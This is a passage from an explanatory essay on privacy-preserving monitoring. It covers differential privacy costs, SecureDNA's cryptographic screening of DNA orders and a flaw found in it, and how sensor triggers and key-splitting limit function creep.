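To publish a count with this protection, the delivery company can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The noise is smaller than 3/ε in 95% of cases. Suppose 3,000 of three million people moved faster than 5 m/s. With an ε of 0.1, the published count will usually be within 30 of the true count, a negligible error of at most 1%.

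Rare events are different because noise can hide them. If the company publishes a noisy count of people moving faster than 9 m/s, the true count may be above zero even when the published count is zero. The company therefore needs more than the three million measurements required by the rule of three to show that the rate is below one in a million.

| ε | How sure an outsider who starts at 50% can become that you were in the data | Usual size of the noise | Measurements needed |
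|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Possibly certain | 0 | 3 million |
| 1 | 73% | Up to 3 | 3.6 million |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | Up to 30 | 24 million |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | Up to 300 | 231 million |

Differential privacy requires little extra data for ordinary behaviour but much more for the rare behaviour that strict guarantees are about. Strong protection for each person can mean measuring many times more people.

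The protection also weakens with repetition. If the company publishes a count every month with an ε of 0.1, the ε values for someone who appears in every count add up to 1.2 over a year, and an outsider who started at 50% could become 77% sure. The noise protects people only from readers of the statistics, since the company still has the exact records.

The technique is useful for building a model and for slow checks that the model still holds. A robot can't use it to locate a pedestrian, because noise large enough to hide the pedestrian would make the position useless. Brandon and colleagues rejected it for their satellites because it protects one record among many, and they had only one.

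### SecureDNA

SecureDNA, which a foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, uses secure computation to check DNA orders against a list of hazards. DNA manufacturers don't have to reveal their customers' orders, which they want to keep confidential, and SecureDNA doesn't have to reveal its list, which could help someone evade the screening. The system is a working example of private monitoring, even if its list misses some hazards.

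1. Software at the DNA company turns each sequence it has to check into a number h, and disguises it by raising it to a random power r.
2. It sends the result, hʳ, to several keyservers. Each has a share of a secret key k, and together their replies give hʳᵏ.
3. The software removes r, which leaves hᵏ, and sends that to a database server.
4. The database contains known hazards in the same form, as numbers raised to the power k. The server replies whether there is a match.

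A toy version uses only remainders after division by 23. If h is 3 and r is 4, the keyservers receive 12. They use a key of 7 to turn it into 16. Raising 16 to the third power undoes the effect of r = 4 and gives 2, the same remainder as 3⁷. The keyservers receive only 12, which other sequences could have produced with other values of r.

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues worked out much of this from SecureDNA's source code, because the written descriptions left out important details. They report that the system answers in near real time.

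| Who | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The DNA company | The whole order, and whether it matches a hazard |
| Operators of the keyservers | How many sequences a company's access token was used to check, and when |
| Operator of the database server | The same, plus which disguised sequences match, and the exemption list of any customer with permission to order hazards |
| The curator | The list of hazards in plain form |

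Mathematicians had already proved the underlying cryptography secure, but Sherman and colleagues found a flaw in how the system's parts identified themselves to each other. The DNA company's software could verify that it had reached a genuine server, but the servers couldn't verify who had contacted them. A corrupt keyserver could therefore pose as an honest DNA company and use up that company's quota of queries to explore the hazard list. The researchers built a working version of the attack but rated the risk as low because an attacker would first have to take over a server or its credentials. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixes the flaw.

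The quotas themselves were weak because a DNA company could choose its own limit, up to any 64-bit number, and create as many access tokens as it liked. SecureDNA's team replied that its main defence was unpublished software that monitors for unusual behaviour and alerts staff. So the system still depends on monitoring its users, even though it was designed to keep orders private.

It also depends on the foundation, which generates the secret key, issues the certificates that all the others rest on, and distributes the software. Dividing the key among several servers protects it from any one of them, but not from the foundation. Customers can also avoid the system altogether, for example by buying a synthesis machine for less than $50,000.

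### Did the sensor record the truth?

A cryptographic proof about data covers only what the sensor recorded. If mud covers the delivery robot's camera, the company can still prove that approved software processed a genuine, unaltered picture and found no pedestrians. Similarly, someone can hide an AI data centre by putting a wall between it and the sensor. Secure computation has the same weakness, because a satellite can supply false figures and the protocol will still combine them correctly.

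Trask and colleagues think smart meters don't need verified inputs, because nobody involved has a reason to falsify the data. That may be right when the data is used for advice on saving energy, but not when it's used for billing, since a customer whose meter reads low pays less. Signatures and tamper-proof cases help, but somebody has to inspect the cases.

### Choosing the trigger

A sensor that reports only specified situations needs a detector, and a detector for rare situations needs examples. If the delivery robots have one near miss in 10,000 hours, they have to work for ten million hours to collect 1,000 examples, and nobody knows beforehand which seconds will matter. If the company saved only the moments around sudden braking, it would lose the near misses in which the robot failed to brake, which its engineers need most. Federated learning, one of the techniques Trask and colleagues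 list, can train a shared model while the recordings stay on each robot, but the robots still have to make the recordings, and somebody usually has to label them.

Even a sensor that transmits almost nothing reveals something. It has to confirm regularly that it is working, because silence could mean that all is well or that somebody has unplugged it. If these messages always have the same length and go out at fixed times, they reveal only that the sensor is working. An alarm reveals much more. A country with a million sensors, each raising one false alarm a year, would have about 2,700 false alarms a day. If the sensors were meant to detect hidden AI systems, inspectors would have to enter thousands of innocent people's buildings every day or start ignoring alarms.

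Someone also has to choose what triggers a transmission. A microphone that provably transmits nothing unless it detects a gunshot would be fairly harmless. A software update could make it provably transmit nothing unless it detects a political slogan, and the new proof would be just as valid. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools can serve good or bad purposes, and say we must always ask "ideal for whom?". Tegmark and Omohundro also accept that people will need ways to agree on the terms built into secure hardware and to change them when conditions change.

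The law sets eCall's purpose, so a carmaker can't widen it alone. For smart meters, Trask and colleagues suggest giving environmental or privacy groups a share of control. The same could work for street sensors if every change to the trigger needed the consent of the operator, the council and a residents' group. That would make function creep slower and more public, and probably no technique can do more than that.

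### When investigators need the recording

The three locations that eCall stores are enough to send an ambulance, but not to explain why the car crashed. Similarly, a record of alarms would do little to help investigate an accident that the delivery robot's monitor missed.

As a compromise, the robot could encrypt its video, keep it for 30 days and then delete it. The key could be split, as in SecureDNA, so that two of three keyholders (for example, the company, a court and the residents' group) must agree before the footage can be opened. Staff couldn't browse the recordings, and a thief would get only encrypted files. But the video would still exist for a month, and any two keyholders could agree to open it for a purpose unrelated to safety.
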